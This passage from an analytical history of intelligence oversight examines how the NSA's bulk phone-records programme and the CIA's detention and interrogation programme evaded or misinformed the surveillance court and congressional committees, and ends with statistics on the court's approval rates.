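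Walton concluded that the safeguards had been broken so often that they had "never functioned effectively". Nearly all the records concerned people who were not under investigation, and he wrote that this alone would ordinarily be enough to refuse an application. The court had made an exception because officials swore that the collection was vital and promised to restrict its use, but Walton no longer trusted them to keep that promise.

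Walton also questioned whether the programme was worthwhile. In almost three years it had produced 275 reports to the FBI, naming 2,549 telephone numbers. The government cited three preliminary investigations that the FBI had opened because of these reports, but Walton did not think opening an investigation was particularly significant in itself.

Even so, he let the NSA go on collecting. From 2 March its analysts needed the court's approval for each number they wanted to search, unless there was an imminent threat to life, in which case they had to report the search by the end of the next business day. According to Lawfare's account of the order, he didn't halt the programme because he considered it important to national security and thought bulk collection could be lawful if the NSA followed the rules. His belief that the programme was important rested on sworn statements by the government,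 whose other statements he had just found unreliable.

A wider review of the NSA's systems then found more violations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the internet case, *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Walton, J.) (June 2009)*, reports an admission that the agency had generally ignored the court's limits on sharing Americans' details with other agencies. In the telephone case, the Clearinghouse's *In re Application of the Federal Bureau of Investigation for an order* reports that the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had been able to access some of the data, against the rules. Walton ordered weekly reports on everything the NSA shared outside the agency.

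On 3 September 2009, six months after imposing the restriction, Walton lifted it and let the NSA approve its own searches again. That month the agency told the court about several more cases of mishandled data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Application of the Federal Bureau of Investigation for an Order*, signed on 30 October, set more detailed conditions. It let up to 125 analysts search the records and required the NSA to get the court's approval before introducing any automated search. Justice Department lawyers had to review a sample of the reasons for approving numbers at least twice in each renewal period. These rules seem to have helped. From late 2009 to late 2013 the government reported only ten types of violation, mostly isolated mistakes, though one involved nearly 3,000 files of call records that the NSA had kept beyond the five-year limit.

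The board found no evidence that anyone in the programme acted in bad faith. The NSA still evaded the court, because its statements were false whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Casey, by contrast, knew what his sentence about the mines left out. Threatening prosecution for concealment would have done little to prevent the false reports of 2006 to 2008, because their writers apparently believed them. To catch the errors, someone independent would have had to examine the computers. The court had no staff to do this and learned of the violations only because government lawyers reported them.

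### A larger internet programme

The internet collection went wrong in similar ways. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Walton, J.) (October 2009)*, the NSA's review found eleven new areas of concern, and the agency stopped collecting internet metadata until it could resolve them. Judge Walton then ordered it not to collect any more or access what it already had, except to meet an imminent threat to life. The programme stayed shut for months, so the court could evidently keep a bulk collection programme closed, at least after the agency itself had suspended it.

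The government later asked to restart the programme on a much larger scale, covering many more facilities. John Bates, who had become the court's presiding judge, answered in a 117-page opinion, probably in July 2010. He found that for years the NSA had continuously collected kinds of data that the court had not authorised. He refused to let the agency use some of the improperly collected data, but he approved the larger programme.

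Kollar-Kotelly had accepted bulk collection in 2004 partly because it would concentrate on channels rich in terrorists' messages. Bates allowed collection beyond those channels, which turned her exception into a general method, and he acknowledged that the vast majority of the messages would not be relevant individually. Unlike the judges of 2006 to 2008, who could plead ignorance, he knew the programme's record in detail when he approved its expansion, which fits the definition of acquiescence. He might have answered that the law allowed the collection and that he had imposed conditions, in which case his acquiescence was proper.

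The NSA ended the internet programme in 2011 because it found the results had limited value. Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, Democrats on the Senate intelligence committee, later said they had spent much of that year pressing officials for evidence that it worked. If their questions had an effect, this is a rare case of closed-door oversight helping to end a programme.

### What members of Congress could read

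Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2009. Congress extended it briefly, then for a year in February 2010 and for four more years in May 2011. The executive branch gave the full intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers the court's first order on telephone records, the government's first application, and briefings on the programme. In 2001, the White House had shared the secret only with committee leaders.

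In December 2009 the Justice Department also sent the intelligence committees a five-page paper on the two bulk programmes and encouraged them to let all members of Congress read it. Members could read it only in a secure room during a limited period, and could not copy it or take notes away. Most could not bring an adviser, because members' personal staff are not eligible for the clearance that the programme required. Officials were available to answer questions, so members' main source of advice about the programme was the people who ran it.

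The paper disclosed that the court's orders covered "substantially all" of the calls handled by the companies, including calls within the United States. A member who read that sentence knew the most important fact about the programme. But the paper included no legal analysis to explain how a law about relevant records had come to cover nearly all of them. It described the limits on searches but not how many people a search could reach. It acknowledged "technical compliance problems and human implementation errors", but did not disclose Walton's finding, nine months earlier, that the NSA had never designed its systems to obey the rules.

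Both committees offered the paper to their chambers before the 2010 extension. Before the 2011 extension, the Senate committee offered an updated version, but the House committee did not. More than 80 new representatives had joined the House after the 2010 election, too late to have seen the earlier paper. They could still attend briefings, but they would have needed to know that there was something to ask about.

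The executive branch had encouraged wide distribution of the earlier paper. In 2011 the House committee, not the NSA or the White House, kept the information from other members of Congress. Russell and his colleagues had done something similar in the 1950s, but the House committee had been created to end such habits.

### Wyden's warnings and Clapper's answer

Wyden knew about the programme as a member of the Senate committee and thought the public would object to it, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying why. In May 2011, during the debate on the four-year extension, he warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Udall gave similar warnings. Senators, at least, could read the paper to find out what the two men meant. Congress still passed the extension.

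Wyden could have described the programme on the Senate floor, since the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate. His colleagues might then have disciplined him and removed him from the committee. The committee could also have voted to start a process for making the information public, but he was in the minority there. He hinted instead, which kept his access and alerted people who already had some idea of what to look for.

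At an open hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper answered, and then, "Not wittingly." This was false. Wyden's office had sent him the question a day earlier and afterwards gave him a chance to correct his answer, but he did not do so publicly. On 5 June, *The Guardian* published a court order that Edward Snowden had leaked, which showed that the NSA was collecting the telephone records of millions of people.

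Clapper first said that he had given the least untruthful answer he could in a public setting. He then apologised to the committee and said he had been thinking of a different programme, not Section 215. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because he could not have chosen his words to protect the Section 215 programme without having it in mind.

Clapper's answer is poor evidence that agencies deceive their overseers, though it is probably the best-known example. Wyden asked the question because he knew the answer. The committee had received the court's order and the government's application, so its other members could have known it too. Clapper misled the public, and any members of Congress who had not read the paper. For nearly three months no senator who knew better contradicted him in public, partly because doing so would have revealed a secret.

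### A misinformed court and an informed committee

| Question | Surveillance court, telephone records, 2006–2009 | Intelligence and judiciary committees | Other members of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did officials tell? | The judges | The committees of both chambers | All members before the 2010 extension; in 2011 all senators, but not all representatives |
| When? | More than four years after the collection began | Before the extensions of 2010 and 2011 | Before the votes, if they received the paper |
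| How accurately? | Truthfully about the scale, falsely about the searches | In detail, with the first order and application | Five pages, open about the scale, with no legal reasoning |
| What could they do? | Refuse renewal, restrict searches | Question officials, amend the law, seek disclosure | Vote against the extension, without saying why in public |
| What did they do? | Renewed the orders, then restricted searches for six months | Let the law continue, though Wyden and Udall protested | Extended the law twice |

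The NSA evaded the court, apparently without intending to, on how it used the records, but not on what it collected. The judges knew they were approving the collection of records of nearly everyone's calls, which is what caused the outcry in 2013. There is a strong case that the congressional committees acquiesced. They had documents, staff with clearances and, in 2010 and 2011, a law that would expire unless Congress acted. The four committee leaders who heard about warrantless surveillance in October 2001 had none of these.

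Members outside the committees are harder to judge. A senator who never went to the secure room resembles Saltonstall, who preferred not to know, but a representative elected in 2010 may have been unaware of the room.

### Had Congress approved it?

After the leak, the government argued that Congress had already accepted that Section 215 allowed bulk collection, because it had extended the section twice while the programme was running and the executive branch had offered members a paper about the programme. Under the doctrine of ratification, courts presume that when Congress re-enacts a law without changing it, it knows how judges and agencies have interpreted the law and adopts their interpretation. The surveillance court accepted the government's argument in August 2013, in its first opinion explaining the telephone programme, and William Pauley, a federal district judge in New York, did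 so in December.

If higher courts had accepted this argument, agencies would have gained much more from briefing their overseers, because a member of Congress who read five pages in a guarded room, without a lawyer, would have helped to change the meaning of a public law.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board rejected the ratification argument on several grounds. Ratification can help settle an ambiguous law but cannot override a clear one, and the board thought Section 215 was clear. In 2010 and 2011 the surveillance court had written no opinion on the programme for Congress to adopt. Members outside the four committees could not read even the orders and applications. Congress had only postponed the section's expiry date, not re-enacted it. If a secret reading of a law could become binding in this way, the public could not know what the law was or hold its representatives responsible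 for it.

The government's argument was stronger for the Senate than for the House. Every senator had two chances to read that the orders covered substantially all of the companies' calls, and choosing not to is a poor excuse for not knowing. But a law must pass both chambers, and in 2011 the House committee did not show the updated paper to the other representatives.

Outside judges could consider the question only because of Snowden's leak. In an earlier case, brought by Amnesty International, the Supreme Court had turned away people who feared surveillance but could not show that the government was watching them. The ACLU sued within days of the leak, and the leaked order showed that the government had collected the plaintiffs' call records. The appeals court wrote that they "need not speculate" about this, as quoted in emptywheel's *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215*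 (2015).

On 7 May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York reversed Pauley's decision. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (Lynch, 2015), the judges held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. They reasoned that Congress could not have ratified a programme that the public and many of its own members did not know about. They also found the government's reading of "relevant" far too broad, because it did not tie the records to any particular investigation. They did not decide whether the programme was constitutional.

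The court therefore treated the secrecy of the briefings as a reason they could not count as consent. It did not have to decide whether the committees, which had known about the programme, should have objected. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al*, Judge Robert Sack pointed out that the ruling rested on a statute, so Congress could in effect overrule it by passing another. The Congressional Research Service noted that, now that the programme was public, renewing Section 215 unchanged might have counted as genuine ratification.

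### The end of bulk collection

Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so Congress had to decide openly whether to renew it. It let the section lapse for a day and then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which Barack Obama signed on 2 June. The act banned bulk collection under Section 215 and left the call records with the telephone companies. The government could still get a court order, based on a specific phone number or other identifier, requiring a company to produce the connected records each day, and then a second set based on what the first contained. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later observed that Congress had heard from a range of officials and interest groups before passing the act, and had taken clear positions on the points they disputed.

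Many of the legislators who voted for the act had also voted for the extension in 2011. This makes the ratification argument look weaker, because when Congress could debate the programme openly, it did not approve it in the form that the government said Congress had already accepted. Still, these legislators might not have ended bulk collection earlier even if they had understood it, since public opinion had also changed.

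At the end of June 2015, Judge Michael Mosman of the surveillance court allowed the NSA to resume bulk collection while it moved to the new system. He noted that the New York appeals court's rulings did not bind his court. The collection ended on 29 November.

The last major ruling came in the criminal case against Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver whom a jury convicted in 2013 of sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that his was the only case in seven years in which the telephone programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought that the FBI might have found him without the programme. Intelligence officials had nevertheless cited his case to Congress and the public as proof of the programme's value.

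In September 2020 a federal appeals court in California ruled on his appeal that the collection of his phone records had broken the surveillance law, because they were not relevant to any particular investigation when the NSA obtained them. It said the collection may also have violated the Constitution. But the judges upheld his conviction because they found, after reading the classified record, that the phone data had not tainted the evidence at his trial. They also found that officials who had given the public a different impression of the data's importance were wrong.

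## CIA detention and interrogation, 2002–2014

The CIA also defended a secret counterterrorism programme by citing the terrorists it had helped to catch. From 2002 the agency held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad, and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them. These included forced nudity, days without sleep, and waterboarding, which simulates drowning. The CIA last waterboarded a prisoner in March 2003, and President Barack Obama ended the whole programme when he took office in January 2009.

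President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to capture and detain terrorists in a covert action order on 17 September 2001. The programme therefore qualified for the Gang of Eight exception, which the NSA's interceptions probably did not. But the White House limited disclosure further, letting the CIA tell only the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The same few people were being told about the interceptions.

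### Who in Congress heard what

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) is the most detailed account of what Congress learned. Republican members, including Chambliss and Burr, disputed much of it in *Minority Views* (2014). The two sides agree on most of these dates.

| Date | Who heard | What they heard |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2001 | Senate committee | The CIA would report each person it detained; the limits on interrogation were uncertain |
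| 4 September 2002 | Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi, House committee leaders | The techniques, though Pelosi disputes the details |
| 27 September 2002 | Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, Senate committee leaders | The same briefing, according to the CIA |
| 4 February 2003 | Pat Roberts, the new Senate chairman | The CIA's case against a committee assessment of the techniques |
| 2003 | Jane Harman, senior Democrat on the House committee | The plan to destroy videotapes of interrogations |
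| October–November 2005 | Selected Republican senators outside the committee | The value of the programme, during talks on a bill to limit it |
| 15 March 2006 | Full Senate committee | Detention, without the techniques or the sites of the prisons |
| 6 September 2006 | Full Senate committee | The techniques, hours before Bush made the programme public |

James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, gave the first of these briefings. According to the committee's study, quoted in emptywheel's *James Pavitt*, he disavowed torture but told the senators that the boundaries on interrogation techniques were uncertain. Ten months before their leaders heard about the techniques, senators therefore had a reason to ask what the CIA was planning.

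Pelosi said in 2009 that CIA briefers had told her in September 2002 that the agency was not using waterboarding. The CIA had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, the programme's first prisoner, the month before that briefing. According to the agency's chart of its briefings, also released in 2009, officials had described the techniques already used on him. If Pelosi's memory is right, the briefers lied to her or did not know what their colleagues had done.

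The chart is not strong evidence against Pelosi. Graham accused the CIA of listing two sessions with him that never took place, according to emptywheel's *Senator Bob Graham* (2009). He also complained that officials briefed the leaders two at a time, which stopped them comparing what they had heard. He said he had never compared notes with Pelosi about her briefing, which was three weeks before his own. Chambliss and colleagues acknowledge that some of the restricted briefings have no transcripts, and without one nobody can now establish what Pelosi heard.

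### Graham's request and Roberts's answer

Graham sent the CIA several requests for more information, and in late November 2002 he asked for the committee to make its own assessment of the techniques. He was due to give up the chairmanship in January, and the CIA put off further briefings until he had left the post, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014), which draws on the committee's study. In an internal email, the agency's liaison to Congress wrote that the aim was to "get off the hook on the cheap".

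Roberts succeeded Graham. At a meeting on 4 February 2003, someone on Roberts's side asked the CIA about Graham's proposal, and Stan Moskowitz, the agency's head of congressional affairs, discouraged it. Roberts dropped the idea at once, according to the CIA memo of the meeting, which emptywheel's *Senator Bob Graham* (2010) quotes.

The CIA evaded Graham by waiting for him to leave. Roberts had the same powers as Graham but acquiesced, giving up a review that the committee would begin six years later. The CIA wrote the memo that records his reaction, and its officials had an interest in recording that a chairman agreed with them. But the committee did not carry out the review while he was chairman.

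When Harman learned in 2003 that the CIA planned to destroy its videotapes of interrogations, she wrote to the agency and urged it to reconsider. Like Jay Rockefeller, who wrote a letter about the NSA that summer, she sent her objection to the people whose conduct worried her and could not discuss it with most of her committee.

The White House could extend briefings to more senators when this suited it. In autumn 2005 Congress was debating the Detainee Treatment Act, which restricted how the government could treat prisoners. At the direction of the vice president's office, the CIA briefed Republican senators who did not sit on the intelligence committee. They included Ted Stevens and Thad Cochran, who held senior posts on the appropriations committee, and the majority leader, Bill Frist. The intelligence committee found that the CIA meant the briefings to influence negotiations over the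 bill. Chambliss and colleagues reply that the law let the president inform any senator he chose, and that an agency hiding from Congress would not have offered extra briefings. The briefings do rebut a charge of total secrecy, but most members of the intelligence committee, which was responsible for overseeing the CIA, still knew less than the senators whose votes the administration wanted.

In March 2006 Goss, by then the CIA's director, gave the full Senate committee a briefing on detention that did not describe the interrogation techniques. He had heard about them in 2002 as chairman of the House committee.

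### The destruction of the tapes

The videotapes showed the interrogations of two prisoners, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. On 31 October 2005 John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel, wrote to colleagues about Senator Carl Levin's proposal for an independent commission on the treatment of detainees. The proposal seemed to be gaining support, and Rizzo thought the commission would bring the tapes to light. He offered to be "the skunk at the party again" and ask whether the agency could try once more to get approval to destroy them. Another CIA lawyer, who had seen the tapes, agreed that the sooner they settled the matter the better, because commissions tend to demand documents very broadly.

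The Senate defeated Levin's proposal on 8 November. The CIA destroyed the tapes the next day, over the objections of the White House counsel and the Director of National Intelligence.

This is the clearest episode so far in which the agency itself, rather than the White House, kept something from Congress. Reagan had approved the mining of Nicaragua's harbours, and Bush's aides decided who could hear about the NSA's interceptions. Here the White House's lawyer opposed what the CIA did, and the emails show that the CIA's lawyers had a congressional inquiry in mind.

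The Senate committee learned that the tapes had been destroyed from the *New York Times* in December 2007. *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study* (Feinstein 2014) describes the hearing that followed. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director who by then led the CIA, testified that the destruction had been acceptable partly because Congress had not asked to see the tapes. Dianne Feinstein answered that the committee had not known they existed. Harman had known of them, and although she had not asked to watch them, she had asked the CIA to keep them.

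### The Senate study

Hayden assured the committee that it had lost nothing important, because the CIA's cables from the prisons described the interrogations in detail. He offered to let members or staff read them. Rockefeller, by then the chairman, sent two staff members, who spent months reading thousands of cables on nights and weekends. The Republican vice chairman, Christopher Bond, also chose two readers. By early 2009 they had found that the interrogations were far harsher than the CIA had told the committee.

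On 5 March 2009, just after Feinstein became chairwoman, the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole programme. Earlier briefings had led to private letters and one abandoned proposal, but the cables persuaded nearly every member of both parties to support an investigation.

The committee would usually have read the documents it requested in its own offices, but Leon Panetta, Hayden's successor, proposed that the staff read them at a building the CIA leased in northern Virginia. Feinstein and Bond accepted with conditions. The agency hired contractors to read every page several times before the staff could see it. By 2012 it had handed over more than six million pages without an index.

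In August 2009 the Justice Department widened a criminal investigation to cover CIA interrogations. Bond then withdrew the Republican staff from the study. The CIA would not instruct its employees to speak to the committee while they might face prosecution, so the investigators interviewed no one and used the inspector general's earlier interviews, including one with George Tenet, the CIA's director when the programme began. Chambliss and colleagues object that the Justice Department closed its investigation at the end of August 2012, which left more than three months to question witnesses before the committee voted.

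The committee approved the study on 13 December 2012 by nine votes to six. It did not vote to send a revised summary for declassification until April 2014, and then spent months negotiating redactions with the White House and the CIA. Feinstein released about 500 pages on 9 December 2014. The full study, more than 6,700 pages long, remained classified (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2014).

One of its 20 conclusions was that the CIA had "actively avoided or impeded congressional oversight of the program". For example, the CIA gave its first briefings late, delayed until Graham had gone, excluded ordinary members until 2006, and refused that year to give Rockefeller the documents he wanted. The destruction of the tapes also supported this conclusion.

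The committee also identified about three dozen inaccurate statements in testimony Hayden gave it in April 2007. The Center for Public Integrity lists several, including his claims that interrogators did not withhold medical care and that the American armed forces had used all the techniques in training. He also said he knew of no CIA staff who had expressed concerns, although agency records described some as close to tears after watching waterboarding. By then the whole committee knew about the techniques, so limited access no longer explained what its members did not know.

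Other parts of the government got wrong information too. In July 2003 the CIA's general counsel told senior White House officials that interrogators had waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 2001 attacks, 119 times and Abu Zubaydah 42 times. The true figures were 183 and 83. The Justice Department had not anticipated such frequent use when it approved the technique as legal. That month officials decided not to tell Colin Powell, the secretary of state, about the techniques because they feared he would "blow his stack".

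### The CIA's reply and the minority's rebuttal

In a reply to the committee dated June 2013, since released with deletions (CIA, 2025), the CIA agreed that it had been unprepared to run prisons, had never properly tested whether the techniques worked, and had let the contractors who devised them judge their effectiveness. It also conceded that it had used the waterboard more often than it told the Justice Department. But it denied resisting oversight. It argued that misleading everyone in the way the committee described would have taken a conspiracy lasting years and involving three directors and many analysts and officers.

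The CIA also attributed the small audience to the White House, which had limited briefings to two leaders from each committee, but admitted that it "undoubtedly was comfortable" with this limit. It maintained that those leaders had heard regularly about the programme and that the inspector general had told them about its problems. The agency had given them his 2004 review, which described harsh conditions and mock executions at one prison, and his 2005 report on the death there of a prisoner, Gul Rahman.

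If the leaders read the inspector general's reports, they knew about serious abuses well before their colleagues learned of the techniques. The reports are a better argument for acquiescence than the 2002 briefings, because the inspector general was not trying to make the programme look good.

The minority made a similar case, citing the CIA's count of more than 35 briefings for members and staff of the Senate committee between 2002 and 2008, more than 30 for the House committee, and over 20 written notifications. It argued that the committee could not say how much its leaders had learned, because it had not questioned anyone who attended the restricted briefings. It also noted that the CIA had responded to Rockefeller's suspicions by planning a detailed briefing for him. Hayden, whom the study criticised at length, was the only director who briefed all the members of both committees on the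 programme.

These arguments deserve weight, but the total number of briefings is weaker evidence than it seems. Like the count of Allen Dulles's 27 appearances in 1958, it does not show what the listeners learned. The CIA's figures also extend two years past September 2006, when officials could first discuss the techniques with ordinary members.

The minority is also inconsistent about when the techniques began. Chambliss and colleagues count from August 2002, when the CIA began to use methods the Justice Department had approved, to defend the timing of the first briefings. On that count the leaders were briefed within about two months, part of which Congress spent in recess. But they count from 15 April, when interrogators began to deprive Abu Zubaydah of sleep, keeping him awake for 126.5 of 136 hours, to defend the value of the techniques. On that count the House leaders were briefed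 almost five months late, and the Senate leaders later still.

### What the documents settle

Both sides' evidence shows that the CIA briefed committee leaders on the techniques in September 2002, after it had begun using them, and did not brief the full Senate committee for another four years. Chambliss and colleagues agree that the full committee should have been told "much earlier", but argue that the restriction was lawful, citing the Gang of Eight provision. However, that provision lists eight leaders, and the White House let the CIA brief only four.

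The dispute over Rockefeller's document request is mostly about wording. In January 2006 the chief of staff to the Director of National Intelligence wrote to him, refusing to give the full committee access to more than 100 documents connected with the inspector general's 2004 review. On White House instructions, the letter instead offered access to the committee's two leaders and their staff directors. The study treats this as a refusal, and the minority treats it as an offer of access. Rockefeller could read the documents himself, but he had asked for the whole committee to be able to read them.

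The documents also show that the CIA gave its overseers false information. The agency admits this in general, and it acknowledged in its official reply that Hayden's testimony "contained some inaccuracies" and that it should have prepared him better. It denies that anyone meant to mislead. The documents don't settle whether that is true of most of the statements, because one official may have sincerely repeated a claim that another should have corrected. The NSA's false reports to the surveillance court came about in much this way. The email about Graham, however, records a motive, and the minority's chapter on congressional oversight does not mention it.

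The most bitter dispute was over whether the techniques worked. This bears on oversight because the CIA asked senators to trust its examples of success. Feinstein's staff examined 20 of these examples and rejected all of them. The agency fully stood by 11, admitted what it considered minor errors or loose wording in eight, and conceded that it had repeatedly misdescribed one, a plot against the American consulate in Karachi.

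Much of the disagreement comes from the committee's test, which was whether the techniques had produced intelligence that was "otherwise unavailable", as the CIA had claimed to the Justice Department. The committee therefore discounted information that another source had already supplied. The minority thought this absurdly strict, since a prisoner's answer may show analysts why an old report matters, as they believe happened in the search for Osama bin Laden's courier. That is a reasonable point about intelligence work, but it supports only a weaker claim than the one the CIA made to get legal approval. The agency now says it is unknowable whether ordinary questioning would have produced the same answers.

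Some of the CIA's claims about what its interrogations achieved were clearly false. The CIA told its inspector general that Mohammed's interrogation had helped lead to the arrest of Saleh al-Marri, an al-Qaeda agent in the United States. Al-Marri had been in custody since December 2001, and the CIA did not capture Mohammed until March 2003. The minority and the CIA both accept that the claim was wrong, but add that Mohammed's information later helped to prosecute al-Marri.

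Bush's own responsibility is less clear. The committee found no record that CIA officers had described the specific techniques to him before April 2006. But Bush wrote in his memoirs that he reviewed a list in 2002 and rejected two methods. An email of 31 July 2002 shows that the White House asked the CIA's deputy director to brief the president without further details about the techniques. If the briefing went that way, the president's staff were limiting what he heard, as well as what Congress heard.

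### The CIA searches the committee's computers

Panetta had agreed in 2009 that the Senate staff would have a computer network separate from the CIA's. The only CIA employees allowed to enter it were technical staff, who could not share what they saw without the committee's permission. Feinstein (2014) told the Senate in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* how this arrangement failed.

In 2010 the staff noticed that documents they had already received were missing. CIA officers had removed about 870 documents or pages in February and another 50 or so in May. The agency first denied removing anything, then blamed its contractors, then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. On 17 May the CIA apologised, and Feinstein let the matter rest.

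That year the staff also found drafts of an internal CIA study of the same records, which they called the Panetta review. Feinstein said the review acknowledged significant CIA wrongdoing, and that her staff had found it with the search tool the CIA supplied. She did not know whether somebody had put it on the network by mistake or on purpose. Most of it later disappeared.

The review became important in June 2013, when the CIA's official reply disputed findings that, by Feinstein's account, its own staff had accepted. Her staff then took a printed part of the review to the committee's Senate offices. They had blacked out the names and locations that the CIA would have removed, but they had not first shown the papers to the agency's reviewers, which the 2009 agreement required. Feinstein defended this as lawful and within the spirit of the agreement. She had good reasons, citing the tapes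 the CIA had already destroyed and the documents it had withdrawn, but her staff had also broken the agreement's terms.

In late 2013 Feinstein asked the CIA for the complete review, and it refused. On 15 January 2014 John Brennan, who had become director the year before, told her and Saxby Chambliss, the vice chairman, that his officers had searched the committee's computers. The officers suspected that the staff had the review and, without asking them anything, had looked through the committee's own drive, which held its internal work and messages. Feinstein sent Brennan 12 questions about the search, and he had answered none of them when she spoke in March.

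The CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, opened an inquiry and referred the search to the Justice Department as a possible crime. Soon afterwards the agency's acting general counsel filed a crimes report against the Senate staff. He had been the chief lawyer of the CIA unit that ran the interrogation programme from 2004 until it ended, and Feinstein said his name appeared more than 1,600 times in the study. She called his report a "potential effort to intimidate this staff".

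Feinstein made this public on 11 March 2014. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked into the Senate's computers, though two months earlier he had told her about a search. Later that year, Buckley found that CIA employees had improperly entered the committee's part of the network and that the crimes report rested on inaccurate information. Brennan then apologised to Feinstein and Chambliss.

Chambliss and his colleagues spoke of alleged misconduct by both the majority's staff and the CIA. Both sides broke the agreement, but the CIA's breach was more serious. The staff took a document about the agency they were investigating, and their job gave them some claim to see it. The CIA read the staff's files and then asked prosecutors to investigate them. The CIA's own inspector general helped to establish this, and a chairwoman willing to speak in public drew attention to his findings.

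### The killing teams

The CIA had another counterterrorism plan that it did not report at all, if Panetta's account is right. After the 2001 attacks, the agency began planning for small teams to kill al-Qaeda leaders. In June 2009 Panetta learned of the plan, ended it and told the intelligence committees. Feinstein and Bond argued that summer about whether their committee had received proper notice of this programme.

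The agency could have argued that a plan it had not carried out was not yet an activity, but the law also covers significant activities that officials anticipate, and sending Americans abroad to kill people is surely significant. Officials might also have called the plan a detail of the campaign against al-Qaeda that Bush had already approved, but the Casey Accords had rejected the same kind of argument when William Casey made it about the Nicaraguan mines.

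| Question | Committee leaders, interrogation | Full Senate committee, interrogation | Both committees, killing teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did officials tell? | Two leaders from each committee | All members | Nobody, by Panetta's account |
| When? | At least a month after the techniques began | Four years after they began | June 2009, as the plan ended |
| How accurately? | Disputed, with few transcripts | Inaccurately in 2006 and 2007 | Not at all before then |
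| What could they do? | Protest, seek documents, demand notice to the full committee | Question officials, investigate, change the law | Nothing until Panetta told them |
| What did they do? | Graham sought an assessment, Roberts dropped it, Harman and Rockefeller objected to parts | Investigated and published a summary | Argued over whether they had received notice |

On Panetta's account, the killing teams were a plain case of evasion, and the committee members could not have acquiesced in a plan they had never heard of. If Cheney ordered the plan kept from Congress, as reported, most of the blame lies with the White House. The evasion ended only under a director who disagreed with his predecessors' silence.

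The interrogation programme involved both evasion and acquiescence. The White House kept ordinary committee members out, and the CIA misinformed those it did speak to and destroyed evidence. Some committee leaders knew enough to do more than they did. Roberts is the clearest example, but Graham also kept the programme secret from his committee while asking for an assessment of it. The committee showed little sign of capture, since it voted 14 to 1 to investigate. Later votes divided mostly by party, which suggests that loyalty to a president or party can protect an agency without any help from the agency.

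The Senate committee had no more legal power in 2009 than in 2003, when Roberts let the idea of an assessment go. But it had a new chair, the CIA's destruction of its interrogation tapes had been exposed, and Obama was president. He had already repudiated the programme, so his administration had much less reason to block the inquiry than Ford had when he cut off the Pike Committee's access to classified documents in 1975. Even so, the CIA controlled the building where the committee's staff worked, the computer network they used and the supply of documents, and the executive branch decided how much of the report the public could read.

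The study also came too late to stop the programme. The CIA had last used the waterboard six years before the committee voted to investigate, and the prisons were closed. Chambliss and colleagues complained, with some reason, that the final study contained no recommendations. The CIA did adopt eight reforms of its own in response to the study, including better records of what it tells Congress. Nobody has shown that a committee could carry out such an inquiry into an active programme that the president wanted to keep.

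## The surveillance court's approval record and the Carter Page wiretaps

Senate investigators read the CIA's cables and learned how far the agency had misled them. Judges on the surveillance court rarely see an agency's files, only its application and its answers to their questions. Critics call the court a rubber stamp because it approves nearly everything, and its approval of bulk collection strengthened the charge. But even a judge who studies an application closely can approve a bad one if the agency has left something out. The court approved four such applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

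### Twelve refusals in 34 years

The usual evidence for the charge comes from annual reports under the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, compiled them into one table, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*. From 1979 to 2012 the government presented 33,745 applications and the court rejected 12, or about one in 2,800, all in 2003 or later. The totals are approximate because the government changed what it counted over the years.

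Even the count of 12 rejections may be too high. Three were only partial refusals, and EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2017*, an earlier edition, notes that the court rejected four applications in 2003 but approved one of them later the same day, after the government amended the proposed orders. But the table leaves out a 1997 application that the court declined to approve as written and the government then asked to withdraw.

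In October 2013, four months after the first Snowden leaks, Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge, answered the critics in a letter to Senator Patrick Leahy. Walton (2013) explained that the annual figures covered only final applications, and that the government often changed or dropped a draft after learning that a judge would not approve it. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to "substantive changes" in 24.4 per cent of matters, either to the government's information or to the powers it received, not counting corrected typing errors. The official figures for the whole of 2013 list only 34 modified applications out of 1,588, or about 2 per cent.

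Walton acknowledged that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court had caused it, could be a judgement call. He was also defending his own court with figures from a single quarter, though he thought that quarter was typical.

Later statistics support him. In 2015 Congress required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish yearly figures. Its count includes changes to draft orders, and it treats a draft as denied if the government drops it after learning that the court would not grant it. The table below covers proposed wiretaps and physical searches, using figures from EPIC for the years to 2023, the Administrative Office for 2024 and the Department of Justice (2026) for 2025.

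| Year | Proposed applications | Orders modified | Refused in part or in full | Share modified or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,485 | 310 | 34 | 23% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 353 | 71 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 245 | 67 | 27% |
| 2019 | 863 | 224 | 53 | 32% |
| 2020 | 489 | 121 | 34 | 32% |
| 2021 | 391 | 97 | 23 | 31% |
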